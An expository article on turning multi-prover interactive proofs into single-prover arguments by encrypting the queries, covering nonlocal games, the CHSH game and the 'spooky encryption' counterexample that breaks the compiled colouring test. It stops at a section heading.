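# Compiling multi-prover proofs into single-prover arguments by encrypting the queries

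## Background: separated provers, and encryption that can be computed on

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may cheat, and the verifier usually has far less computing power. The verifier asks questions that depend on coin tosses, checks the answers, and accepts or rejects the claim. A multi-prover interactive proof (MIP) has two or more provers, who cannot communicate during the questioning. This separation lets the verifier check claims that it could not check with only one prover.

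A compiler here is a general method for turning a protocol with several provers into a protocol with one. The single prover receives encrypted questions (all of them in some versions, all but the last in others), and the encryption lets it compute answers without reading those questions. Cryptographers first proposed this in the late 1990s. The original version is not secure in general, and much of the later work has tried to determine when the method is secure.

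### What one prover can establish

In the usual practical setting, a client with a weak machine pays a server to run a long program and wants evidence that the result is right without rerunning the program. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, describes the history of interactive proofs with this problem in mind.

Cheating provers may succeed by luck. The soundness error of a proof is the highest probability with which they can make the verifier accept a false statement. An error of 1/3 is low enough to start with, because the verifier can repeat the protocol with fresh coin tosses, and the probability that cheating succeeds every time shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions.

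The coin tosses matter because a prover that could predict the questions could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the interaction would add nothing to an ordinary written proof. With coin tosses, the gain is large. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed around 1990 that one prover can establish exactly the statements in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the input), however long it takes.

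### Why a second prover helps

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced the model with several provers in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. They compared the verifier to an interrogator checking the alibi of two suspects. The suspects have prepared a joint story, but they are held in separate rooms and neither can foresee what the other will be asked. Their second example was a bank customer who proves their identity by inserting two cards into a machine that keeps the cards from communicating. The aim was to do cryptography without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, by relying on physical separation instead. Compilers do the reverse, replacing physical separation with a hardness assumption.

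A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already been asked. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed that a claim has a multi-prover proof exactly when a verifier could check it by consulting an oracle, meaning a table of answers that is complete before the first question and so can't be adapted to the questions asked.

Two provers are enough to get the effect of a table. *Non-deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, describes a protocol in which the verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the other. The second prover sees that question without the others, so its possible answers amount to a fixed table. If the first prover sticks to that table, it can't adapt its answers to the other questions. If it departs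 from the table on any question, a verifier with 100 questions catches the mismatch with probability at least 1/100. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of escaping every time is below 1 in 20,000, even if the provers confer between rounds, as long as they are kept apart during each one.

Babai and colleagues proved that every problem in NEXP has an interactive proof with two provers. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than PSPACE. Adding more provers would not extend this beyond NEXP, as Fortnow and colleagues had already shown.

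Kalai gives the form of the theorem that is useful to the client with the weak machine. Any computation of T steps has a two-prover proof in which the verifier sends each prover one question and gets one answer. The length of the questions and answers is polynomial in log T, and log T is about 40 for a computation of a trillion steps. The verifier's running time is the length of the input times a factor polynomial in log T, and the provers' work is polynomial in T.

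The table of answers can also be written out as a document that lists, for each prover, the answer to every question the verifier might ask. Such a document is a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a long proof that the verifier checks by reading only a few randomly chosen places. If questions are about log T bits long, the number of possible questions, and therefore the length of the document, is polynomial in T. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, reduced the amount the verifier must read to three bits for a constant soundness error, which repetition then lowers. A PCP alone does not solve the client's problem, because the document is at least as long as the computation and someone would have to send and store it.

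### Three kinds of strategy

How well separated provers can cheat depends on what they share. The simplest example is a nonlocal game, which *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) treats as an abstraction of a one-round proof with two provers. A referee draws a pair of questions (x, y) from a known distribution and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. They return answers a and b, and a fixed rule decides whether they both win or both lose. The players may agree on any plan beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards. The value of the game is the best winning probability for a given kind of player. If the players are cheating provers and winning means that the verifier accepts, the value is the soundness error.

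A strategy determines a probability P(a, b | x, y) for each pair of answers a, b given each pair of questions x, y.

In a local strategy, also called classical, each answer depends only on that player's own question and on randomness r that the players shared in advance:

P(a, b | x, y) = Σᵣ p(r) · A(a | x, r) · B(b | y, r)

In a quantum strategy the players share an entangled state ψ, which they prepared before the game, and each measures their own part of it in a way that depends on their own question. With M(a|x) for Alice's measurement operators and N(b|y) for Bob's, this gives

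P(a, b | x, y) = ⟨ψ| M(a|x) ⊗ N(b|y) |ψ⟩

A no-signalling strategy may correlate the answers in any way, provided that neither player could learn anything about the other's question from their own answer. Formally, the sum of P(a, b | x, y) over b must be the same for every y, and the sum over a must be the same for every x. With more than two players, the joint answers of every group must reveal nothing about the questions to the rest. The definition does not require that anyone could carry out the strategy.

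Every local strategy is also a quantum strategy, and every quantum strategy is no-signalling. One small game shows that neither converse holds.

### The CHSH game

The CHSH game is named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, and restates their 1969 inequality in physics. The questions x and y are independent random bits. The answers a and b are also bits, and the players win if a XOR b equals x AND y. That is, their answers must be equal unless both questions are 1, when they must differ.

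| x | y | To win | If both always answer 0 | The no-signalling strategy that always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a = b | win | (0,0) or (1,1), probability 1/2 each |
| 0 | 1 | a = b | win | (0,0) or (1,1), probability 1/2 each |
| 1 | 0 | a = b | win | (0,0) or (1,1), probability 1/2 each |
| 1 | 1 | a ≠ b | lose | (0,1) or (1,0), probability 1/2 each |

Local players can win with probability at most 3/4. In a deterministic strategy, let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's answers to the questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. To win on every row they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. But the three equalities make all four bits the same, so the last condition fails. Every deterministic strategy therefore loses at least one of the four rows, and always answering 0 loses exactly one. Shared randomness doesn't help, because it only averages over deterministic strategies, and an average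 cannot exceed the best of them. Lamontagne (2025), in *Non-local Boxes*, writes all 16 deterministic strategies in a single formula. Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, points out that each wins on either three rows or one.

Quantum players can win with probability cos²(π/8), about 0.854. They share a pair of entangled quantum bits. Depending on the question, Alice measures hers at angle 0 or π/4, and Bob measures his at π/8 or −π/8. For this state, the probability that the answers agree is the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. The difference is π/8 on the first three rows, where the players want to agree, and 3π/8 on the last, where they want to disagree. So they win with probability cos²(π/8) whatever the questions. Tsirelson's inequality shows that no entangled state or choice of measurements does better.

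The no-signalling value is 1. The strategy in the last column of the table has the formula

P(a, b | x, y) = 1/2 if a XOR b = x AND y, and 0 otherwise.

A go-between who sees both questions can toss a fair coin to get Alice's answer a, then set Bob's answer b to a XOR (x AND y). The players then win every time. Yet Alice's answer is a fair coin toss, and so is Bob's, because a fair coin stays fair whether or not it is flipped over. Neither answer alone therefore reveals anything about the other player's question. Physicists call this the PR box, after Popescu and Rohrlich, who gave it a physical meaning in 1994, though *Feats, Features and Failures of the PR-box* traces it to earlier mathematical work by Tsirelson. Separated players cannot implement it without the go-between, even with entanglement, because it exceeds the quantum limit.

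The same gaps appear when the provers try to prove something false. In an example from Cleve and colleagues, two provers claim that they can colour a ring of n points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible for odd n. The verifier sends each prover a point, either the same one or two neighbours, and checks that the colours match for the same point and differ for neighbours. For a ring of three points, local provers pass with probability 5/6 and quantum provers with probability about 0.933. No-signalling provers always pass, according to *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025).

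Requiring the players to win several copies of CHSH at once does not fix this, because the PR box wins every copy with certainty. Repetition does reduce the chances of local players. They can win two copies with probability 10/16, rather than the 9/16 they would get by playing each copy separately, because each player sees both of their own questions before answering either. Their chances still fall exponentially with the number of copies, and Ambainis proved that the exact long-run rate is a factor of about 0.809 per copy.

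### Why separation is hard to guarantee

A client who rents two servers cannot confirm from their answers that the servers are not communicating, because colluding servers can produce any answers that isolated ones can. Arora, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *A computational test of quantum contextuality, and even simpler proofs of quantumness*, therefore call non-communication a physical and non-falsifiable assumption.

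Physicists who run such games in the laboratory usually place the devices so far apart, and demand answers so quickly, that no signal travelling at the speed of light could pass between them in time. At 300 kilometres, an honest device has one millisecond to compute its answer. The client would also have to know where the machines are, which a remote server's operator can misreport. Kalai considers the assumption that the provers can't communicate unrealistic for cryptocurrencies, and for cloud computing possibly too strong, or at the very least expensive. The client has to pay two providers to do the same computation.

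### Encryption in place of walls

A prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read the questions, so a protocol that relies on encryption is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Such a proof system is called an argument. Some such restriction is unavoidable if one prover is to prove everything that two can, because a single prover with unlimited power cannot soundly prove anything outside PSPACE. To prove that an argument is sound, one usually shows that any prover that cheats successfully could be turned into an efficient algorithm for breaking the encryption.

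A guessing game defines what it means to break the encryption. An adversary names two messages of equal length. A challenger generates a fresh pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a secret one for decrypting, then encrypts one of the two messages, chosen by a coin toss. The adversary gets the public key and the ciphertext and must say which message is inside. The scheme has semantic security if no efficient algorithm can beat the 1/2 success probability of blind guessing by more than a negligible amount. Negligible means that for every polynomial p, the excess is smaller than 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough, where λ is the security parameter, the number that sets the length of the keys. Encryption must therefore use fresh randomness, because otherwise the adversary could encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext.

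Ordinary encryption would hide the questions from the prover, but then even an honest prover could not answer them. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) solves this by adding an evaluation operation, which takes a public key, an encryption of a message m and a program C, and outputs an encryption of C(m). Whoever runs the evaluation needs no secret key and sees neither m nor C(m). The length of the output depends on λ and the length of C(m), but not on the size of C, so a server can run a very large computation on encrypted data and return a short ciphertext.

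Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009. Most schemes since then rely on learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that it is hard to solve a system of linear equations modulo an integer when each equation contains a small random error. Gaussian elimination would solve the system if there were no errors. Arora and colleagues note that breaking LWE is as hard as solving worst-case lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions.

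Private information retrieval (PIR) is a weaker tool than homomorphic encryption. It lets a client retrieve the entry at position i of a server's database without revealing i to the server. The server could achieve this trivially by sending the whole database, so the definition also requires the messages to be much shorter than the database. To build PIR from homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts i and the server evaluates the lookup program on the ciphertext. PIR is often enough for a compiler, because a prover's answers to all possible questions form a table, and the verifier's question is a position in it.

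## The first proposal: encrypt every query and send them all to one prover

The method first appeared in research on mobile agents, which are programs that their owner sends to run on other people's computers, for instance to do business online. Most security work on these programs dealt with protecting host computers from hostile agents. Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel (1998), in *Ensuring the integrity of agent-based computations by short proofs*, addressed the opposite problem, in which a dishonest host tampers with the agent's computation and sends back a false result. They proposed adding to the result a very short proof of its correctness, which the owner can check once it arrives.

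Aiello, Bhatt and colleagues had a similar application in mind in *Fast verification of any remote procedure call* (2000). In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine asks another machine to run a procedure and waits for the output. They wanted the reply to include a proof that the output was correct, with no extra messages. They announced a one-round protocol for all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The number of bits exchanged was polylogarithmic, meaning it grew only as a power of the logarithm of the statement's length, so the messages would be far shorter than the solution. The protocol was also meant to be witness-indistinguishable, which means that if a statement has several solutions, the verifier can't tell which one the prover used.

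The paper's four authors withdrew it before the conference in July 2000, although it still appears in the proceedings (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016, *Spooky Encryption and its Applications*). According to *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents* (Dwork, Naor and Rothblum, 2016), Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold found problems in the soundness proof shortly after the paper appeared, but had no direct refutation of the protocol. The method therefore remained a plausible heuristic without a proof.

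### The compiler step by step

Kalai credits the general method to Biehl and colleagues, and the name BMW compiler comes from their initials. Its input is a one-round proof with k provers, which consists of a procedure for drawing the questions q₁, …, qₖ, a program Pᵢ that each honest prover uses to compute its answer, and a test that the verifier applies at the end. The compiled protocol has four steps:

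1. The verifier draws q₁, …, qₖ exactly as in the original proof.
2. For each question it generates a fresh pair of keys, public and secret, and encrypts qᵢ under the i-th public key. It sends all the public keys and ciphertexts to the single prover in one message.
3. For each i, the prover uses homomorphic evaluation to run Pᵢ on the i-th ciphertext. This gives an encryption of the answer aᵢ under the same key. The prover sends back all k results.
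4. The verifier decrypts each answer with the matching secret key and applies the original test.

Each question must be encrypted under its own key. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on several ciphertexts together if the ciphertexts share a key, so with a single key the prover could run a program that takes all the questions as input and coordinates the answers. With separate keys, ordinary homomorphic evaluation works on only one question at a time.

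Only someone who holds the secret keys can check the answers, so the proof convinces only the verifier who sent the questions. The verifier also needs new keys for each proof. In *Probabilistically Checkable Arguments*, Kalai and Raz explain why this is necessary for a closely related scheme: a prover can learn something about the secret key by sending a contrived reply and observing whether the verifier accepts it.

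Fully homomorphic encryption did not exist yet, so the original proposals used private information retrieval (PIR). Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky constructed the first single-database PIR scheme in 1997. With PIR, the prover writes out, for each i, a table of the answers Pᵢ would give to every possible question. The verifier's i-th ciphertext is a request for the entry at position qᵢ.

The two forms differ mainly in how much work the honest prover must do. A question of m bits has 2ᵐ possible values, so the PIR prover has to prepare a table of 2ᵐ entries. For a computation of T steps, this is feasible if the questions are about log T bits long. In the homomorphic form, the prover runs Pᵢ only once and needs no table, so the questions can also be long. In both forms, the messages for each question are short, with length polynomial in m and the security parameter λ.

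### A colouring test for two provers

Dodis and colleagues describe a simple proof to which one can apply the compiler. Two provers claim that they can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. The verifier picks a random edge (u, v) and chooses one of three pairs of questions, each with probability 1/3:

- u to the first prover and v to the second;
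- u to both;
- v to both.

Each prover replies with a colour. If the provers got the same vertex, the verifier accepts when the colours match. If they got different vertices, it accepts when the colours differ.

Provers who share a valid colouring always pass. Now suppose that the graph has no valid colouring, and that every attempt to colour it gives the same colour to both ends of at least a fraction ε of the edges. Shared randomness cannot raise the provers' best chance, so one can assume that each of them answers from a fixed colouring of its own. Take any edge (u, v) whose ends have the same colour in the first prover's colouring. If the second prover gives v that colour too, the provers fail when the verifier asks about u and v. If the second prover gives v another colour, they fail when the verifier asks both about v. In either case the verifier catches them with probability at least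 1/3 once it has picked this edge, so it rejects with probability at least ε/3 overall. (Dodis and colleagues count less tightly and get ε/6.)

For example, take four vertices A, B, C and D with an edge between every pair. They need four colours, so with three, at least one of the six edges must have matching ends. Separated provers therefore fail with probability at least 1/18, and they can achieve exactly that by agreeing on a colouring with only one such edge, so the soundness error is 17/18. Thirteen copies of the test, each with its own pair of provers, bring it below 1/2.

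In a large graph, one bad edge among millions would be very hard to find. Petrank proved in 1994 that, for some fixed ε above zero, any NP statement can be translated into a graph that has a valid colouring if the statement is true, and in which every colouring makes at least a fraction ε of the edges bad if it is false. The number of copies needed to reach a given soundness error therefore does not grow with the graph.

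Asking both provers about the same vertex corrects a flaw in the original proposal. Aiello and colleagues started from a PCP, which is a single document, and had the verifier retrieve several entries from it privately. But nothing forces the prover to use the same document for each retrieval. In a colouring proof that checks only edges, the prover could answer the first request from a list where every vertex is red and the second from a list where every vertex is green, and it would pass for any graph. Separated provers could cheat in the same way, so better encryption would not prevent it. Dwork and colleagues describe the flaw as an oversight about whether the answers are consistent, which a random consistency check can correct.

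### An honest run

Without the edge between A and D, the four-vertex graph has a valid colouring with A red, B green, C blue and D red. We write the vertices A to D as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the colours red, green and blue as 00, 01 and 10. Suppose the verifier picks the edge between B and D and decides to ask about a different end in each query.

| Stage | What the verifier sees | What the prover sees |
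|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | The graph; the questions B (01) and D (11); both pairs of keys | The graph and its colouring |
| First message | An encryption of 01 under key 1 and of 11 under key 2 | Two public keys and two ciphertexts it cannot read |
| Prover's computation | Nothing | Two new ciphertexts, made by looking up each hidden vertex in the colouring |
| Second message | After decryption, 01 (green) and 00 (red) | Nothing new |
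| Decision | Different vertices, different colours: accept | Only the outcome, if the verifier reveals it |

If the verifier had asked about B twice, the two ciphertexts would have looked just as unrelated to the prover, because the keys and encryption randomness are independent. The prover would have carried out the same steps, and the verifier would have decrypted "green" both times and accepted.

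The protocol takes two messages. If the scheme encrypts one bit at a time, the first message contains two public keys and four encrypted bits, and the second contains four encrypted bits. That is wasteful for this graph, whose whole colouring fits into eight bits. But for a graph with a million vertices, the colouring takes two million bits, while each question takes only 20. For one copy of the test, the first message then contains two keys and 40 encrypted bits, and the second still contains only four encrypted bits. Running more copies makes both messages longer but doesn't add any messages, because the verifier can send all its questions together.

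### Kilian's and Micali's arguments

Short arguments for NP already existed in 1998, but they required either more messages or a stronger assumption. Kilian's argument, from 1992, uses a collision-resistant hash function, which turns long inputs into short outputs in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. It takes four messages:

1. The verifier chooses the hash function and sends it to the prover.
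2. The prover writes out a PCP, hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. It sends this value, the root of what cryptographers call a Merkle tree.
3. The verifier names the few positions that it wants to read.
4. The prover sends those entries, each with the neighbouring hash values that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

The root commits the prover to one document before it learns which entries the verifier will read. To change an entry afterwards, the prover would have to find a hash collision. Opening an entry in a document of about a trillion entries takes only 40 hash values. The total communication is the security parameter times a polylogarithmic function of the statement's length.

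Micali removed the interaction from Kilian's argument in 1994. The verifier in that argument only makes random choices, so the prover can derive those choices itself by applying a hash function to the root. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check. Micali proved soundness in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function that the prover can only query. Real hash functions are short programs that an attacker can study, and Kalai points out that some schemes are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function.

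Aiello and colleagues tried to get from four messages to two without a random oracle. The first two messages of Kilian's protocol fix the document before the prover sees the positions. If encryption hides the positions throughout, the prover cannot tailor the document to them, and the commitment seems unnecessary. Had this worked, the owner of an agent or the caller of a remote procedure would have received a proof along with the result, and its soundness would have rested on a standard assumption about PIR. Other researchers found no easy substitute. More than a decade later, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2011), in *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge*, knew of only one candidate for a non-interactive argument for NP besides Micali's, and it relied on an elaborate assumption designed for that protocol.

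### Why the scheme looked sound

The argument for soundness starts from the fact that a prover answering one question cannot read the others. Kalai considers a cheating prover that receives encryptions of q₁ and q₂ and whose replies decrypt to a₁ and a₂. Kalai then replaces the second ciphertext with an encryption of 0, padded to the same length. If the encryption is semantically secure, the distribution of a₁ hardly changes.

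To see why, suppose that an efficient test could tell from a₁ whether the replacement had taken place. An attacker could then use the cheating prover to win the guessing game that defines semantic security:

1. The attacker names q₂ and 0 as its two messages and receives a public key with an encryption of one of them.
2. It generates another pair of keys itself and encrypts q₁ under the new public key.
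3. It runs the cheating prover on the two ciphertexts.
4. It decrypts the first reply, which it can do because it made that key, and applies the test to a₁.

The attacker could use the result to tell which message the challenger had encrypted. Semantic security rules this out, so no such test exists. An encryption of 0 doesn't help a cheating prover, because it could have made one itself with the public key. So it seemed that the prover might as well have seen only q₁ when it chose a₁, and only q₂ when it chose a₂, like two provers in separate rooms.

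But the argument covers only one answer at a time. The attacker can decrypt a₁ but not a₂, because the challenger keeps the second secret key, so a change in the relation between the two answers would not help the attacker win the game. Semantic security therefore shows only that, for any fixed q₁, the distribution of a₁ is nearly the same whatever q₂ is, and likewise for a₂ with the questions exchanged. With k questions, the same reasoning shows that the joint answers to any group of them reveal almost nothing about the questions outside the group. This is the no-signalling condition, up to a negligible error.

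The original proof's soundness guarantee covers only provers who follow a local strategy. To extend this guarantee to the compiled protocol, one would have to show that the pair of decrypted answers has nearly the same joint distribution as the answers of some local strategy, or at least that the verifier accepts the pair no more often than it would accept the answers of some local strategy.

The colouring test shows the difference, because the verifier checks only whether the two colours match. One prover might pick a random colour and give it as both answers, while another picks two different colours at random. In both cases each answer, taken alone, is red, green or blue with probability 1/3, but the first prover passes only when the two vertices are the same, and the second only when they differ. A prover that could switch between these behaviours according to the hidden questions would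 pass every time, even on a graph with no valid colouring, and neither answer alone would reveal anything about the other question. Semantic security does not rule out such a prover. Whether one could exist for a real encryption scheme was an open question until Dodis and colleagues answered it in 2016.

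## The counterexample: encryption that lets one prover correlate its answers

Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold were the first to find problems in the soundness proof, and analysed them in an unpublished manuscript that later papers date to either 2001 or 2004. They proved that semantic security excludes signalling, but could not exclude strategies that are neither signalling nor local. They called such interactions "spooky", which recalls Einstein's phrase for entanglement, "spooky action at a distance".

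The manuscript raised the question of whether any semantically secure scheme allows spooky strategies. It framed the question in terms of PIR, but Dodis and colleagues note that it carries over directly to encryption. They proved that if LWE is hard, such schemes exist, and a cheating prover can use them to break the compiled colouring test completely.

### A definition without shared coins

Dodis and colleagues call a strategy spooky if it is no-signalling but every local strategy differs from it noticeably on at least one pair of questions. Their example is the PR box, whose answers are random bits satisfying y₁ XOR y₂ = x₁ AND x₂. They state that every local strategy satisfies this equation with probability at most 1/2 on at least one pair of questions. That seems to contradict the winning probability of 3/4 for local players in the CHSH game.

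The two figures differ because this definition of "local" lets each prover toss coins privately but gives the provers no shared randomness, so their answers are independent. Let A₀ be the probability that the first prover answers 0 to question 0 minus the probability that it answers 1. Define A₁ in the same way for question 1, and B₀ and B₁ in the same way for the second prover. The answers agree more often than they differ exactly when the product of the matching A and B is positive. To do better than 1/2 on every row of the CHSH table, the provers would need A₀B₀, A₀B₁ and A₁B₀ to be positive and A₁B₁ to be negative. The product of all four would then be negative, but it equals (A₀A₁B₀B₁)², which cannot be negative.

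With shared coins, the provers can choose at random among four deterministic strategies, each of which fails on a different row, and so win with probability 3/4 whatever the questions are. The PR box is spooky under either definition, since 3/4 is still far from 1. Under the narrower definition, two provers who both announce the same shared coin toss would also count as spooky, although separated provers can easily do this. The attack doesn't depend on which definition is used, and Dodis and colleagues allow shared randomness later in the paper, when they define encryption that prevents spooky strategies.

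### Evaluating one function under two keys

The counterexample uses an LWE scheme in which the secret key s and the ciphertext c are both lists of n integers modulo a large number q. To decrypt, the owner of the key computes the inner product ⟨s, c⟩ modulo q by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is close to 0 if the encrypted bit is 0 and close to q/2 if the bit is 1, so the owner rounds it to the nearer of the two. The small deviation from 0 or q/2 comes from the random errors that make the scheme secure.

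Clear and McGoldrick had extended this kind of encryption to several keys in 2015, and Mukherjee and Wichs had simplified their scheme. The extension lets a server compute on data that different people have encrypted under different keys. Nobody can read the result unless all the owners cooperate. Given x₁ encrypted under the first key and x₂ under the second, anyone can evaluate a function f with a one-bit output and obtain two lists c₁ and c₂ such that

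⟨s₁, c₁⟩ + ⟨s₂, c₂⟩ = f(x₁, x₂) · q/2 + e (mod q)

where e is a small error. The owners are supposed to add their two inner products first and then round the sum.

Dodis and colleagues observed that with two keys, the owners can almost always round first and add afterwards. Each owner rounds their own inner product to a bit, and the XOR of the two bits equals f(x₁, x₂). But rounding one's own inner product is just ordinary decryption. So c₁ and c₂ are also two ordinary ciphertexts, each under its own key, which decrypt to bits y₁ and y₂ with

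y₁ XOR y₂ = f(x₁, x₂).

The compiler's verifier decrypts each answer separately, so a cheating prover can send it exactly such a pair.

The prover also has to randomise the two inner products. To allow this, Dodis and colleagues modify decryption so that it adds a number attached to the ciphertext before rounding; a fresh ciphertext carries 0. The prover picks a random δ modulo q and attaches δ to the first ciphertext and −δ to the second. The shifts cancel in the sum, but each inner product by itself becomes uniformly random.

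### The rounding step with small numbers

Take q = 64 and e = 2, and write numbers modulo 64 as integers from −32 to 31. A number decrypts to 0 if it lies strictly between −16 and 16, and to 1 otherwise. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two inner products after the random shift. Their sum is 2 if f(x₁, x₂) = 0, and 34 if f(x₁, x₂) = 1.

| f(x₁, x₂) | v₁ | v₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ XOR y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
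| 0 | 20 | −18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 17 | −15 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

Without the error, a sum of 0 would make v₂ equal to −v₁, so both numbers would be equally far from 0 and round to the same bit. If the sum were 32, one number would be near 0 and the other near 32, so the bits would differ. The error matters only when v₁ is close to one of the boundaries at −16 and 16. When f is 0, the bits are wrong for v₁ = −15, −14, 16 and 17. When f is 1, they are wrong for v₁ = −15, 16, 17 and 18. Each case has four wrong values out of 64, or 6.25%.

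The general lemma bounds the failure probability by 2(|e| + 1)/q, which is 6/64 or about 9.4% here. With a modulus of about a billion (2³⁰) and an error of 1,024, the bound falls to about two in a million. To make the failure probability negligible, q must exceed the errors by more than any polynomial factor in the security parameter. This requires a somewhat stronger form of the LWE assumption, but cryptographers commonly believe it.

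This does not violate semantic security. The prover never learns y₁, y₂ or f(x₁, x₂), and each bit alone is very nearly a fair coin toss whatever the questions were. Only someone with both secret keys can see the correlation. If f is the AND function, the two answers behave like the outputs of a PR box. An ordinary computer could therefore win the compiled CHSH game almost every time, which separated players cannot do even with entanglement.

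Rounding each inner product separately no longer works with three keys, even if there is no error. Modulo 64, the numbers 12, 12 and −24 add up to 0, but they round to 0, 0 and 1, whose XOR is 1. For n keys, Dodis and colleagues instead compute f one logic gate at a time. They represent each intermediate value as the XOR of n bits, one encrypted under each key. An XOR gate then needs only ordinary evaluation under each key. For an AND gate, the prover must compute

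(u₁ XOR … XOR uₙ) AND (v₁ XOR … XOR vₙ)

which expands into the XOR of all the products uᵢ AND vⱼ. The two-key method turns each product into one encrypted bit under key i and one under key j, and the prover then combines the bits under each key. A cheating prover can therefore correlate any number of answers, not just two.

### A second scheme, with fully independent keys

The LWE scheme needs a common random string because all its keys depend on the same public random matrix. The compiler, however, requires the verifier to generate the keys independently, so a defender of the compiler could object that the keys should share nothing. Dodis and colleagues answered this objection with a second scheme, which has no common string and no rounding errors but needs much stronger assumptions.

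This scheme uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs such that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs was scrambled if both behave identically. Each public key includes a scrambled program that contains the matching secret key. In the version for the AND function, the program receives the two encrypted questions and the second public key, and then does the following:

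1. It picks a random bit y₁ and encrypts it for the first key's owner.
2. It decrypts x₁ with the secret key it contains.
3. It homomorphically evaluates, on the encryption of x₂, the function that maps x₂ to (x₁ AND x₂) XOR y₁.

The results are encryptions of y₁ and y₂ such that y₁ XOR y₂ = x₁ AND x₂. The program resembles the go-between who implements a PR box, except that it reads only one of the two questions in the clear.

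The no-signalling condition makes it safe to publish a program that contains one's own secret key. Someone who holds only the second secret key can read y₂ but not y₁, and the distribution of y₂ alone does not depend on x₁. They therefore could not distinguish the program from one that uses 0 in place of x₁ and so needs no secret key. The security proof replaces the real program with this one, in steps that no efficient algorithm can detect. For this to work, the evaluated ciphertext must not reveal which function the program applied, even to someone who gives the program malformed keys. Dodis and colleagues use a special encryption scheme with this property.

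The same argument works for any no-signalling strategy for two short questions, so each such strategy has a semantically secure scheme that lets one prover carry it out. Semantic security therefore rules out only signalling strategies, at least for two short questions.

### Breaking the colouring test

The verifier in the colouring test asks about the two ends of an edge or about one end twice, and checks only whether the two colours differ or match as they should. A single cheating prover can pass the compiled test as follows:

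1. It receives q₁ encrypted under the first key and q₂ under the second.
2. It lets f(q₁, q₂) be 0 if the vertices are equal and 1 if they are different. It evaluates f jointly on the two ciphertexts and gets encryptions of bits y₁ and y₂ with y₁ XOR y₂ = f(q₁, q₂).
3. Each colour takes two bits, with red as 00 and green as 01. The prover encrypts a 0 under each public key to serve as the first bit, and uses y₁ and y₂ as the second bits.
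4. The verifier decrypts two colours that match exactly when it asked about the same vertex twice, so it accepts.

The prover ignores the graph. On the graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair, which needs four colours, the prover uses only red and green. If the verifier asks about B and C, it decrypts either red and green or green and red, with about equal probability. If the verifier asks about B twice, it decrypts red twice or green twice. These answers don't come from any colouring of the graph, because B's colour is random each time and only whether it matches the other answer is fixed.

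Separated provers fail on this graph with probability at least 1/18. With the toy modulus of 64, rounding alone would make the single prover fail one time in 16, which is slightly worse than 1/18. With the larger modulus it fails at most about twice in a million attempts, and with the obfuscation scheme it never fails.

Repeating the test does not help the verifier, because repetition drives down a success probability only if that probability starts noticeably below 1. Thirteen copies of the test bring the soundness error for separated provers below 1/2, but the single prover in the compiled version receives 26 ciphertexts and applies the same trick to each of the 13 pairs. If it fails on one copy with probability at most two in a million, it fails on at least one of the 13 with probability at most 26 in a million. Running the copies one after another does not help either, since the prover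 almost always passes each one.

### Which combinations the attack covers

Dodis and colleagues gave a sound multi-prover proof and a semantically secure encryption scheme that together compile into an unsound protocol. So nobody can prove the compiler sound from these two properties alone, unless LWE turns out to be easy and the assumptions behind the obfuscation scheme also fail.

Other combinations may still be sound. The attack requires a scheme in which anyone can evaluate a function across two keys and leave a separately decryptable share under each. Homomorphic encryption alone does not guarantee such a procedure. But the lack of a published procedure for a given scheme should not reassure a client much, because one may still exist. The LWE scheme differs only slightly from a multi-key scheme that other researchers had built for a useful purpose, so it is not an artificial construction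 designed to fail.

Cryptographers also have reasons to design schemes that allow joint evaluation with separate decryption. Dodis and colleagues used it to let several people compute a function of their private inputs in two rounds of messages. In the first round, everyone broadcasts an encryption of their input. Everyone then runs the same joint evaluation and decrypts their own share of the result, and in the second round they combine the shares. The obfuscation version gave the first such protocol that needs no common random string and is secure against participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should.

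Whether the compiled argument is sound depends on the proof as well as the encryption. The colouring test fails because no-signalling provers can pass it on any graph. *How to Delegate Computations*, by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, instead uses proofs that remain sound against no-signalling provers.

### Spooky-free encryption

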